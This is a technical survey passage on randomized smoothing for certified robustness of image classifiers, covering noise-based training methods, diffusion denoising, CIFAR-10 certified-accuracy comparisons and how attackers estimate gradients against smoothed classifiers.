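Once the defender has fixed σ, the certified radius depends only on how reliably the base classifier gives noisy copies of an image the same label. The radius theorem holds for any base classifier, including an ordinary network trained on clean images, but that network's votes on noisy copies are nearly useless. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, attribute this to the mismatch between the clean training images and the noisy copies used in the vote.

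Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a network that had not been trained with noise, and it seemed to give nearly every noisy image the same label. The votes of such a network can be almost unanimous and produce a large certified radius, even though the label is wrong for about nine images in ten.

### Training on noisy copies

The standard remedy is noise augmentation, which means training the network on noisy images. Each training step works as follows:

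1. Take a training image $x$ with its correct label $y$.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ and add it to the image.
3. Compute the loss $-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon)$, where $F_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce this loss.

This costs about as much as ordinary training. It also has a direct connection to the smoothed classifier. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

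$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon)\big]\;\ge\;-\log \mathbb{E}\big[F_y(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The left side is the average loss on noisy copies, which noise augmentation reduces. The right side is the loss of the soft-smoothed classifier, which averages the network's probabilities over the noise. Training on noisy copies therefore lowers an upper bound on the soft-smoothed classifier's loss. The bound can be loose. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on half the copies and 0.1 on the other half, the left side is 1.20 and the right side is 0.69.

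Training and voting should use the same σ. The length of the noise vector hardly varies at a given σ, so training at σ = 0.50 almost never exposes a network to the weaker noise produced at σ = 0.25.

### Noise training and voting tested separately

A smoothed classifier usually combines noise training with voting, so its robustness could come from either. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) separated their effects on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, where they used the same 110-layer network as Cohen and colleagues. They measured accuracy on clean images and after a 20-step PGD attack. Each smoothed prediction used 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

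Gao and colleagues first applied voting to networks trained with and without noise. Accuracy collapsed at a much lower σ for the networks trained without noise. Voting began to protect these networks only at noise levels where they were already losing accuracy on clean images. Cao and Gong had claimed in 2017 that a defender needs noise only at test time, but Gao and colleagues conclude that this is true only when the noise is small.

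They then tested networks trained with noise without the voting. These networks withstood attacks about as well as their smoothed versions did, especially at small σ, so much of the measured robustness seems to come from the training. The comparison is not quite even, because the unsmoothed networks faced ordinary PGD and the smoothed ones faced a version designed for smoothing. An unsmoothed network also has no certificate, even if it withstands these attacks.

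Even with noise training, too much noise reduces accuracy. Accuracy under attack rose with σ at first, approaching the accuracy on clean images, but clean accuracy was falling and eventually lowered accuracy under attack too. The gap between training and test accuracy also narrowed, which suggests that noise makes it harder for a network to memorise individual images.

Gao and colleagues tested this by giving MNIST digits random labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. Without noise, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images. As σ increased, training accuracy fell steadily, while test accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. Training with noise pushes the network to give nearby images the same label, which helps when they belong to the same class but hurts otherwise.

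They also offer a theorem to explain why smoothing reduces accuracy. It models a noise-trained classifier as a weighted vote of the training images, with closer images counting more. Above some noise level, the other images can outvote an image on its own label, so the classifier can no longer fit every possible labelling of them.

On CIFAR-10, this effect is probably too weak to matter at the usual noise levels. Even if the other 49,999 training images all had a different label and were equally far away, they would have to lie within about 4.7σ to outweigh one image. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically about 16 apart, assuming the standard deviation of about 0.2 per colour value that Gao and colleagues report. The simpler explanation is that noise hides details the network needs.

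### SmoothAdv

Noise augmentation improves the vote at the training image itself, but an attacker can look for a nearby image where the vote is worse. SmoothAdv trains the network on such images. Salman, Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each training image, the method searches within ℓ2 distance $r_{\text{train}}$ for the image that most confuses the soft-smoothed classifier:

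$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le r_{\text{train}}}\Big(-\log \mathbb{E}\big[F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\big]\Big).$$

The search uses PGD or a similar attack, with gradients averaged over several noise draws. The training step is then the same as in noise augmentation, but adds the noise to $\hat x$ instead of $x$. To stabilise the search, Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise draws at every attack step and again for the weight update.

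SmoothAdv trains on images that attack the vote over noisy copies, whereas ordinary adversarial training attacks the network without noise. An image that fools the network without noise may have little effect on the vote, so training on it helps less. When Salman and colleagues smoothed networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, certified accuracy was noticeably lower than with SmoothAdv.

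With the largest settings, ten attack steps and eight noise draws, the method requires 80 gradient computations per image for the search and eight for the weight update, compared with one for plain noise training. More draws tended to give higher certified accuracy. A larger search distance $r_{\text{train}}$ raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones, much as a larger σ does.

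SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0, with the same network architecture and certification procedure. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness by itself, but CERTIFY can still prove the robustness of the resulting network.

The new networks are more robust than those of Cohen and colleagues, not just easier to certify. Salman and colleagues showed this by attacking the older networks. The accuracy left after the attack, which is an upper bound on the older networks' true robust accuracy, was lower than the certified accuracy of the new ones.

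Some of the gain may come from selection. Salman and colleagues report the best result at each radius from 640 possible combinations of settings, while Cohen and colleagues chose among four noise levels. Choosing the best result on the test set favours settings that did well by chance, but with 10,000 images this should inflate the result by about a percentage point, far less than the 15 points gained.

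More data also helped, mostly at small radii. Salman and colleagues tried self-training, in which one network labels extra unlabelled images and a second network learns from them. This raised certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25, but only from 38% to 40% at radius 1.0. Pretraining on ImageNet gave similar gains at small radii.

### Losses that avoid the search

Several later methods try to improve the vote without an adversarial search for every image. MACER (Zhai et al., 2020) includes the certified radius in its loss. Vote counts have no gradient, so MACER instead puts each label's average probability over a set of noisy copies into the radius formula, which gives a radius $\hat R$ that is differentiable in the network's weights. The loss is $-\log\hat F_y$, where $\hat F_y$ is the average probability of the correct label, plus a penalty that shrinks as $\hat R$ grows. The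 penalty applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already labels correctly, since enlarging the radius around a wrong label would not help. It drops to zero once $\hat R$ reaches a preset size. Without this cap, images with nearly unanimous votes would dominate training, because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 1.

Consistency regularization, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, penalises disagreement between noisy copies. Sun and colleagues write the added loss as

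$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\varepsilon)\big)\big]+\eta\,H\big(\hat F(x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction for each noisy copy is from the average prediction. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. H is the entropy of the average prediction, which is low when most of the probability goes to one label. The constants λ and η set the weight of each term.

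Suppose that, with two labels and two noisy copies, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.4 on the other. The average is 0.65, but the vote is tied, and the KL term averages about 0.18. If the network gives 0.65 on both copies, the average stays the same, both votes are correct and the KL term is zero. Neither added term depends on the correct label, so they don't penalize a network that consistently predicts "cat" for a frog. The ordinary loss on noisy copies has to correct that mistake.

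Sun and colleagues chose the consistency loss to train the network that selects σ in dual smoothing because it is the fastest of the specialised methods and performs about as well as the others. In their tests, it slightly reduced certified accuracy at small radii and increased it at large ones.

All these losses treat every image much the same way, although noise makes some images unrecognisable and barely affects others. Confidence-aware training, which Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts the loss to each image. It estimates confidence from the share of noisy copies that the network labels correctly. If the share is low, the loss counts only the easiest copies, so the network doesn't have to fit noise that has hidden the object. If the network labels nearly all the copies correctly, the method adds an adversarial loss to extend the radius within which the vote holds. The reasoning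 is that an image with a split vote has little or no radius to enlarge, and trying to force one may reduce accuracy on other images.

### Removing the noise before classification

The methods so far train a separate classifier for each noise level. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and other colleagues introduced in 2020, makes it possible to keep an ordinary classifier trained on clean images. A second network, the denoiser, first tries to remove the noise:

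$$f(x+\varepsilon)=f_{\text{clf}}\big(\text{denoise}(x+\varepsilon)\big).$$

The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier $f$. The theorem holds for any $f$, so a poor denoiser makes the vote less accurate but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes two ways to train a denoiser. One minimises the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. The other, called stability loss, trains the denoiser so that the classifier's output stays the same after noising and denoising. Either way, the defender still had to train a denoiser for the noise being used. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 method certified 41% of images at radius 0.5, slightly fewer than plain noise training did.

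Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise at many different strengths, which is almost exactly what denoised smoothing requires. The main technical difference is that a diffusion model also shrinks the image as it adds noise. At step $t$ its noisy image is

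$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ turns this into ordinary added noise with variance $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. To classify one noisy copy, the defender does the following:

1. Find the step $t$ at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t=\sigma^2$.
2. Add noise to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
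3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the original image.
4. Pass this estimate to the ordinary classifier.

The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual, so σ = 0.25 on the usual scale becomes 0.5. The diffusion step with the matching noise level therefore has $\alpha_t$ = 0.8.

Image generators normally run the model hundreds of times, removing a little noise and adding some fresh noise at each step. Carlini and colleagues found that a single pass works better for classification. Repeated passes produce sharper images, but they add details that weren't in the original and may belong to a different class. A single pass gives a blurrier image that is usually closer to the original.

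A diffusion model makes a better denoiser partly because it trains on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained new models on restricted ranges of noise and measured how often an unchanged classifier recognised the denoised CIFAR-10 images:

| Noise in the denoiser's training | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.25 | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| Only 0.50 | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
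| Only 1.00 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| All three levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Full range of a standard diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

The denoisers trained at a single noise level were almost useless at any other level, stronger or weaker. More surprisingly, each was also worse at its own level than a model trained on all three levels.

The classifier in this experiment was a vision transformer (ViT), a large network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then adapted to CIFAR-10. It is 97.9% accurate on clean images, so denoising still loses a good deal of information. A smaller convolutional network, a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, lost more accuracy. Fine-tuning on denoised images recovered part of the loss for both networks, raising certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 63.0% to 65.5% for the ViT.

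The diffusion model adds a lot of computation at test time. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics card, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes per image, or 14 days for the whole CIFAR-10 test set on one card. They also tried a sampler that takes several denoising steps without adding fresh noise. At σ = 1.00, it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy, so one certificate would take about an hour.

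### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares the main methods. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images. The methods from 2019 and 2020 are mainly of historical interest, though they remain common baselines. The SmoothAdv figures come from the conference version of its paper, and those for the other specialised methods come from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues. "Extra data" means any images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set.

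| Method | Year | Extra data | σ | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 2019 | No | Best of 0.12 to 1.00 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| SmoothAdv | 2019 | No | Best of 0.12 to 1.00 | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| SmoothAdv with self-training | 2019 | Yes | Best of 0.12 to 1.00 | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
| MACER | 2020 | No | Best of 0.25 to 1.00 | 71 | 59 | 46 | 38 |
| Consistency | 2020 | No | Best of 0.25 to 1.00 | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
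| Denoised smoothing | 2020 | No | Best of 0.25 to 1.00 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Ensemble of networks (Horváth and colleagues) | 2022 | No | Best of 0.25 to 1.00 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| Diffusion, Wide-ResNet | 2022 | No | 0.25, but 0.50 at r = 1.0 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 2022 | No | 0.25, but 0.50 at r = 1.0 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion, ViT | 2022 | Yes | 0.25, but 0.50 at r = 1.0 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
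| Diffusion, fine-tuned ViT | 2022 | Yes | 0.25, but 0.50 at r = 1.0 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

SmoothAdv, MACER and consistency regularization reach almost the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and above, although their losses look quite different. A defender could reasonably pick whichever takes the least compute to train. At radius 1.0, none of the later methods in the table improves on SmoothAdv by more than one percentage point without extra data.

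Diffusion models help most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model generates content from the wrong class, which would explain why the method falls behind at radius 1.0. Among the methods in the table that use no extra data, the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet is the most accurate at radii 0.25 and 0.5. It is a fairer test of denoising than the ViT, which also benefits from far more training images.

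The ranking at radius 0.25 depends on which noise levels the comparison includes. Carlini and colleagues list SmoothAdv with extra data at 74.9% certified accuracy, below the 79.3% of their own diffusion method, but the conference version of SmoothAdv reports 80%. Most of the gap between the two SmoothAdv figures is probably because Carlini and colleagues considered only σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, whereas Salman and colleagues also used 0.12, which can certify radii up to 0.46. The diffusion method might also do better at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.12, so these results don't settle which method is stronger at that radius.

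In December 2025, Sun and colleagues still credited diffusion-based denoising with the best certified accuracy at small radii. But when they ran the ViT version without fine-tuning at σ = 0.25, they got 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 35.3% at radius 0.75, well below the 63.0% and 45.3% in the table. They used 10,000 noise draws instead of 100,000, which matters a great deal at radius 0.75, where a certificate allows only three dissenting votes in 10,000 but about 100 in 100,000. At radius 0.5 the allowed share differs much less, 1.8% against 2.1%, so the smaller sample is unlikely to explain the whole six-point gap. Their dual smoothing results also use 10,000 draws, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

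In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined diffusion denoising with classifiers that had already been trained for robustness. After denoising, they apply a second, local smoothing step to bring the denoised copies closer together. They report that this raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36% to 53%, so diffusion methods may not remain weak at larger radii.

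Fu and Wang claim a much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, over 98%, which is some 20 points above the best denoised smoothing, but this figure needs careful reading. They adapt a pretrained ViT to noisy images by training only a small number of added weights. The version that trains the fewest, about 81,000 instead of 86.6 million, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a product of two small matrices to some of them.

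That comparison is invalid because the columns of their table are noise levels, while the figures they quote for earlier methods are for certified radii. At σ = 0.25, they list 98.2% certified accuracy for a classifier with 97.0% clean accuracy, which is impossible if both figures describe the same smoothed classifier and test images. They also report 94.6% at σ = 1.00, where Cohen and colleagues reached 47% even at radius zero.

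One possible explanation is that they added the noise after enlarging the images to 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for this kind of ViT. Each original pixel would then cover 49 noisy ones, and averaging them would reduce σ = 1.00 to about 0.14. The certified radius would also apply to the enlarged image, where a change to the original image has seven times its original ℓ2 norm. Training a few added weights on noisy images may still be an effective, low-compute alternative to a denoiser, but these figures do not show how much certified accuracy it gains.

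## How smoothed classifiers are attacked

Researchers attack smoothed classifiers to test how robust they are beyond their certificates. PGD needs a gradient, but a vote over noisy copies of an input has no usable gradient. Attackers therefore replace the vote with a smooth substitute and estimate its gradient by averaging over many noise draws. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

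### Why the vote has no usable gradient

The classifier's prediction on each noisy copy counts as one vote. A tiny change to the image alters that vote only if the copy lies almost exactly on a decision boundary. The vote count is therefore constant nearly everywhere, with jumps at a few places. Where it is constant, its gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

The exact vote share does have a gradient, because averaging over Gaussian noise makes it smooth. A result known as Stein's lemma gives this gradient without differentiating the network:

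$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\varepsilon)=c\}\right].$$

The attacker draws noise, keeps the draws for which $f$ returns the label $c$, and averages them. Salman and colleagues tested this kind of estimator on CIFAR-10 and found the attack quite weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

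A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the label gets half the votes. A single draw gives a vector with a typical length of √(3,072/2)/σ, or about 157, while the true gradient can be at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 1.6. The attacker would need about 9,700 draws at every step just to reduce the error to the size of the largest possible gradient.

### Replacing votes with scores

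The usual substitute for the vote is the soft-smoothed classifier, which averages $F_c$, the network's probability for label $c$, over the noise:

$$G_c(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[F_c(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \nabla_x G_c(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x F_c(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The second equation is the basis of EOT. It means an attacker can differentiate the network at several noisy copies of the input and average the gradients.

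Salman and colleagues also derive this substitute from the vote itself. A network computes a raw score $z_c$ for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$F_c=\frac{e^{\beta z_c}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}.$$

Ordinary networks use β = 1. As β grows, the probability of the top label approaches 1 and the average score approaches the vote share. A larger β makes the average score a more accurate substitute for the vote share, but also flatter and harder to optimise. Salman and colleagues used β = 1 and suggested trying other values in future work.

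The label with the highest average score can lose the vote. Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.55 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.05 on the rest. Its average is 0.35, so an attack on the scores has succeeded, but the correct label still wins the vote by 60% to 40%. An attacker can use the scores to search for a perturbation but has to test the result on the votes.

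One noise draw is usually not enough to estimate the gradient. Athalye and colleagues encountered this problem when attacking stochastic activation pruning, a CIFAR-10 defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it with a single step along a single random gradient. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and fixed a numerical instability. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

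### Two ways to average

An attacker who draws $m$ noise vectors $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_m$ can average either before or after taking the logarithm in the loss. For an untargeted attack on an image with the correct label $y$, averaging the scores first gives

$$\nabla_x\left[-\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x+\varepsilon_i)\right]=-\frac{\sum_i\nabla_x F_y(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\sum_i F_y(x+\varepsilon_i)}.$$

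This is the gradient of the loss of the averaged score. Computing a separate loss for each copy and averaging the gradients gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla_x\big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon_i)\big]=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\nabla_x F_y(x+\varepsilon_i)}{F_y(x+\varepsilon_i)}.$$

The two formulas are identical when $m$ = 1. With more draws, they give different weights to the copies. With only two labels, $\nabla F_y=F_y(1-F_y)\nabla z$, where $z$ is the logit of the correct label minus that of the other. Leaving out factors common to all copies, the weights on $\nabla z$ are:

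| Correct label's score on one copy | Weight with averaged score, $F_y(1-F_y)$ | Weight with separate losses, $1-F_y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Averaging the scores before computing the loss concentrates the attack on noisy copies that the network is undecided about, because their votes are easiest to change. If the attacker instead computes a separate loss for each copy, the attack concentrates on copies that the network already gets wrong, where the attacker has nothing left to gain.

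Averaging the separate losses can lead the attacker to prefer the wrong perturbation. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a score of 0.4 on every noisy copy, and the label loses every vote. Another gives it 0.9 on 70% of the copies and 0.0001 on the other 30%, so the label still wins the majority. The average of the separate losses is 0.92 for the first perturbation, which succeeds, and 2.84 for the second, which fails. The loss of the averaged score ranks them correctly, at 0.92 for the first and 0.46 for the second.

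According to Salman and colleagues, an attack that uses separate losses looks for an adversarial example of the base classifier that still works under noise, while an attack that uses the averaged score targets the smoothed classifier directly. They call this difference crucial in practice and note that Cohen and colleagues had found attacks with separate losses ineffective.

Separate losses are nevertheless common in general-purpose attacks on randomized classifiers. The EOT attack in the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) averages the gradients of separate losses. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula that does the same in its evaluations. Anyone who runs such an attack on a smoothed classifier without changing the loss may overestimate the classifier's robustness.

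The gradient of the averaged score's loss is a biased estimate for finite $m$, because the logarithm of a sample average does not on average equal the logarithm of the true mean. Salman and colleagues found that it still works very well, probably because the gradient's denominator is a single positive number and so affects only the gradient's length. PGD discards that length when it normalises the step, and the numerator is an unbiased estimate up to a constant factor.

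### The attack step by step

Used as an attack, SmoothAdv combines PGD with the gradient of the averaged score's loss. For an image $x$, an ℓ2 budget $r$, $k$ steps, $m$ EOT samples and a step size α, an attack of this kind works as follows:

1. Start with the perturbation δ = 0, or with a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Draw $m$ noise vectors and add each one to $x+\delta$.
3. Run the network on the $m$ copies, average the scores and compute the loss.
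4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image and divide it by its own ℓ2 length.
5. Move δ by α along the gradient for an untargeted attack, or against it for a targeted one.
6. If δ is longer than $r$, shrink it to length $r$. Then clip $x+\delta$ so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until $k$ steps are complete.
8. Run PREDICT on $x+\delta$ with fresh noise, and count a success only if the resulting label meets the attacker's goal.

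Clipping after shrinking keeps the perturbation within its size limit because $x$ has valid pixel values, so clipping can't move the perturbed image farther from $x$. The attacker clips the perturbed image but not its noisy copies, because the defender doesn't clip them either.

An attacker who reuses the same noise draws at every step, as SmoothAdv does in training, risks finding a perturbation that works only for those draws. Athalye and colleagues found a similar failure in the testing of an ImageNet defence that randomly rescales and pads each image. Its designers had attacked a small fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. When Athalye and colleagues drew from the whole distribution of patterns, accuracy fell to zero and every targeted attack succeeded.

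The final check also needs fresh noise, for the same reason, and enough noisy copies to estimate the vote. Suppose 10% of the noisy copies get a wrong label and the attacker tests one copy after each of 20 steps. The attacker then has an 88% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, even though the correct label easily wins the vote. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies another randomized defence, notes that evaluations typically use only about 10 to 30 samples, and recommends declaring success only after taking enough samples to approximate the exact average classifier.

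Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter test, which requires a wrong label on all ten random runs. An image that gets a wrong label on 90% of its noisy copies would pass only 35% of the time, even though a wrong label probably wins the vote.

Salman and colleagues count an image as correct only if PREDICT returns the right label, so an abstention counts as an error. With fewer vote samples, PREDICT abstains more often and the same perturbations seem more damaging. In a targeted attack, an abstention isn't a success because the classifier hasn't returned the target label.

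### What the attack costs

The search takes $k\times m$ gradient computations per image. With 20 steps and 128 samples, that is 2,560 gradients for one image and 25.6 million for the CIFAR-10 test set.

The final vote can take longer than the search for an adversarial image. Salman and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each prediction, which takes about 15 seconds on Cohen and colleagues' hardware. If computing one gradient takes about as long as three ordinary runs of the network, the search takes a little over a second.

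The running time depends on more than the product $k\times m$. A graphics card can process the $m$ copies in parallel if they fit in its memory, but it has to run the steps one after another. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* points out that processing the copies in parallel no longer saves time when other images already fill the card. For example, in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), raising $m$ from 5 to 10 made the attack only slightly stronger but much slower, because the extra copies could not run efficiently in parallel.

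A white-box attacker only needs more time to overcome this. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, since a defence that takes ten times as long to attack isn't any more robust.

A black-box attacker with a fixed number of queries must choose between averaging several samples at each query point and making more updates. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with 5 or 10 samples per query point. Averaging weakened the defence even though it left the attacker with only a fifth or a tenth as many updates.

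### More samples or more steps

Averaging over $m$ independent draws reduces the typical error of the gradient by a factor of √m, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. To see what this does to an attack, suppose that the random part of a one-draw gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient. In 3,072 dimensions the random part is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{1+100/m}$:

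| EOT samples $m$ | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The cosine is the fraction of each step that goes in the right direction. It grows almost as fast as √m at first, but more samples add little once the estimate is nearly right.

Noise can also average out over steps. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 20 steps of 0.05, using one sample per step moves the perturbation about 0.10 in the right direction and 0.22 in random directions. Using 128 samples per step would move it 0.75 in the right direction, enough to use the whole budget. Taking 2,560 steps of 0.002 with one sample each requires the same number of gradients as the 128-sample attack, and moves the perturbation about 0.51 in the right direction and only 0.10 in random directions. These figures hold if the true gradient keeps the same direction throughout.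 If it turns as the image changes, taking more steps also lets the attack follow it.

The step size α matters as much as the number of steps k. Salman and colleagues set α to $2r/k$, which fixes the total distance at twice the budget r for any k. In this example, 2,560 steps under that rule would still move only 0.10 in the right direction. An attacker who uses fewer samples per step in order to take more steps therefore has to let the total distance grow.

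Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this trade on real defences. They took five attacks that had used averaging, reduced the number of samples to one, and adjusted the number of steps and the step size:

| Defence | With averaging, $k\times m$ | Success | One sample, $k$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
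| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The discontinuous activation is deterministic, but the original attack averaged over random perturbations to obtain a useful gradient. For stochastic activation pruning, the ten samples that Athalye and colleagues used were unnecessary with 500 steps. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attribute these results to implicit averaging across iterations. They also tested a defence that randomly rotates ImageNet photographs, using a fixed total of 50 gradients. Ten steps with five samples each and 50 steps with one sample each both achieved 100% success for untargeted attacks and 99% for targeted ones.

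They conclude that averaging helps an attack only when a defence is random enough, and that many defences aren't. Smoothing is a more demanding case, since its noise at σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm nearly 28 times that of a perturbation of size 0.5.

Using one sample per step also gives an untargeted attack on the vote the wrong objective. Each gradient comes from the loss of a single noisy copy, so many small steps together follow the average of the separate losses. Normalising every step makes this worse, because a copy whose vote is already settled then counts as much as an undecided one. Extra steps can fully replace extra samples only if the attacker follows the gradient of the score itself, without taking its logarithm or normalising the steps.

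### Targeted attacks

With the averaged score, the two kinds of attack solve these problems:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta}\,\big[-\log\hat G_y(x+\delta)\big],\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta}\,\big[-\log\hat G_t(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $t$ is the target label, $\hat G$ is the average score over the $m$ draws and δ has to stay inside the budget.

Separate losses are less harmful in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one. By Jensen's inequality, their average is at least as large as the loss of the averaged score, so a targeted attacker who pushes the average low enough also lowers the loss of the averaged score. An untargeted attacker can raise the average without raising that loss.

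The averaged score can even be the noisier choice at the start of a targeted attack, when the target's score is tiny on almost every copy. Suppose the target scores 0.01 on one of 16 copies and 0.0001 on the other 15. That one copy then has 87% of the weight in the gradient of the averaged score's loss, so using 16 copies reduces the noise little more than using one.

Kaur and colleagues avoid this problem by maximising the target's average logit:

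$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_t(x+\delta+\varepsilon_i).$$

Every copy has equal weight, and the gradient estimate is unbiased. However, the target's logit can rise while another label's logit rises faster, so raising it doesn't guarantee more votes for the target. Kaur and colleagues preferred this loss because the resulting images looked more like the target class, but they did not compare success rates.

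A targeted attack on a smoothed classifier has to move many noisy copies of an image to the same label. The gradient for one copy combines a part that raises the target label's score under most noise draws with a part that works only for that draw. If the target is "truck", a perturbation built from the second part may change the label of one noisy frog image to "truck" but leave the others as "frog" or change them to "cat". Votes for "cat" would help an untargeted attack by taking votes from "frog", although a single wrong label must still get more votes than "frog". They don't help the targeted attack and may even prevent "truck" from winning.

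Averaging gradients over noise draws cancels much of what varies between draws and leaves the direction they share. Kaur and colleagues made targeted perturbations on ImageNet for a network smoothed at σ = 0.5, using 300 steps with 20 draws per step. The changed images showed recognisable features of the target class, whereas the same procedure on an undefended network produced something closer to noise. The ℓ2 budget was 40, enough to change every colour value by about 0.1, so these images illustrate the shared direction but are not evidence about attacks at the usual budgets.

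Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, call this agreement between gradients "gradient consensus" and measure it as the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients under two random transformations. They argue that randomized smoothing is vulnerable because it preserves this consensus, which their defence tries to destroy. For a classifier that averages its scores over the noise, however, low consensus doesn't necessarily hide a weakness from the attacker, because if the gradients cancel in the average, the average score is insensitive to small changes in the image.

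### How many samples are enough

Salman and colleagues measured how attack strength depends on $m$ by attacking the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. They ran untargeted attacks of 20 steps, with between 1 and 128 samples per step. At each radius, they reported the highest accuracy under attack among the classifiers for the four noise levels.

With one noise sample ($m = 1$), SmoothAdv was weaker than plain PGD on the base classifier. Plain PGD ignores the noise and doesn't target the vote, but its gradient is consistent from step to step. As $m$ increased, SmoothAdv became stronger and the gap between empirical and certified accuracy narrowed. Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 samples.

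Under the 128-sample attack at radius 0.5, the classifiers' accuracy was between their own certified accuracy, 43%, and the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv-trained classifiers, 58%. At radius 1.0, it was between the two certified accuracies of 22% and 38%.

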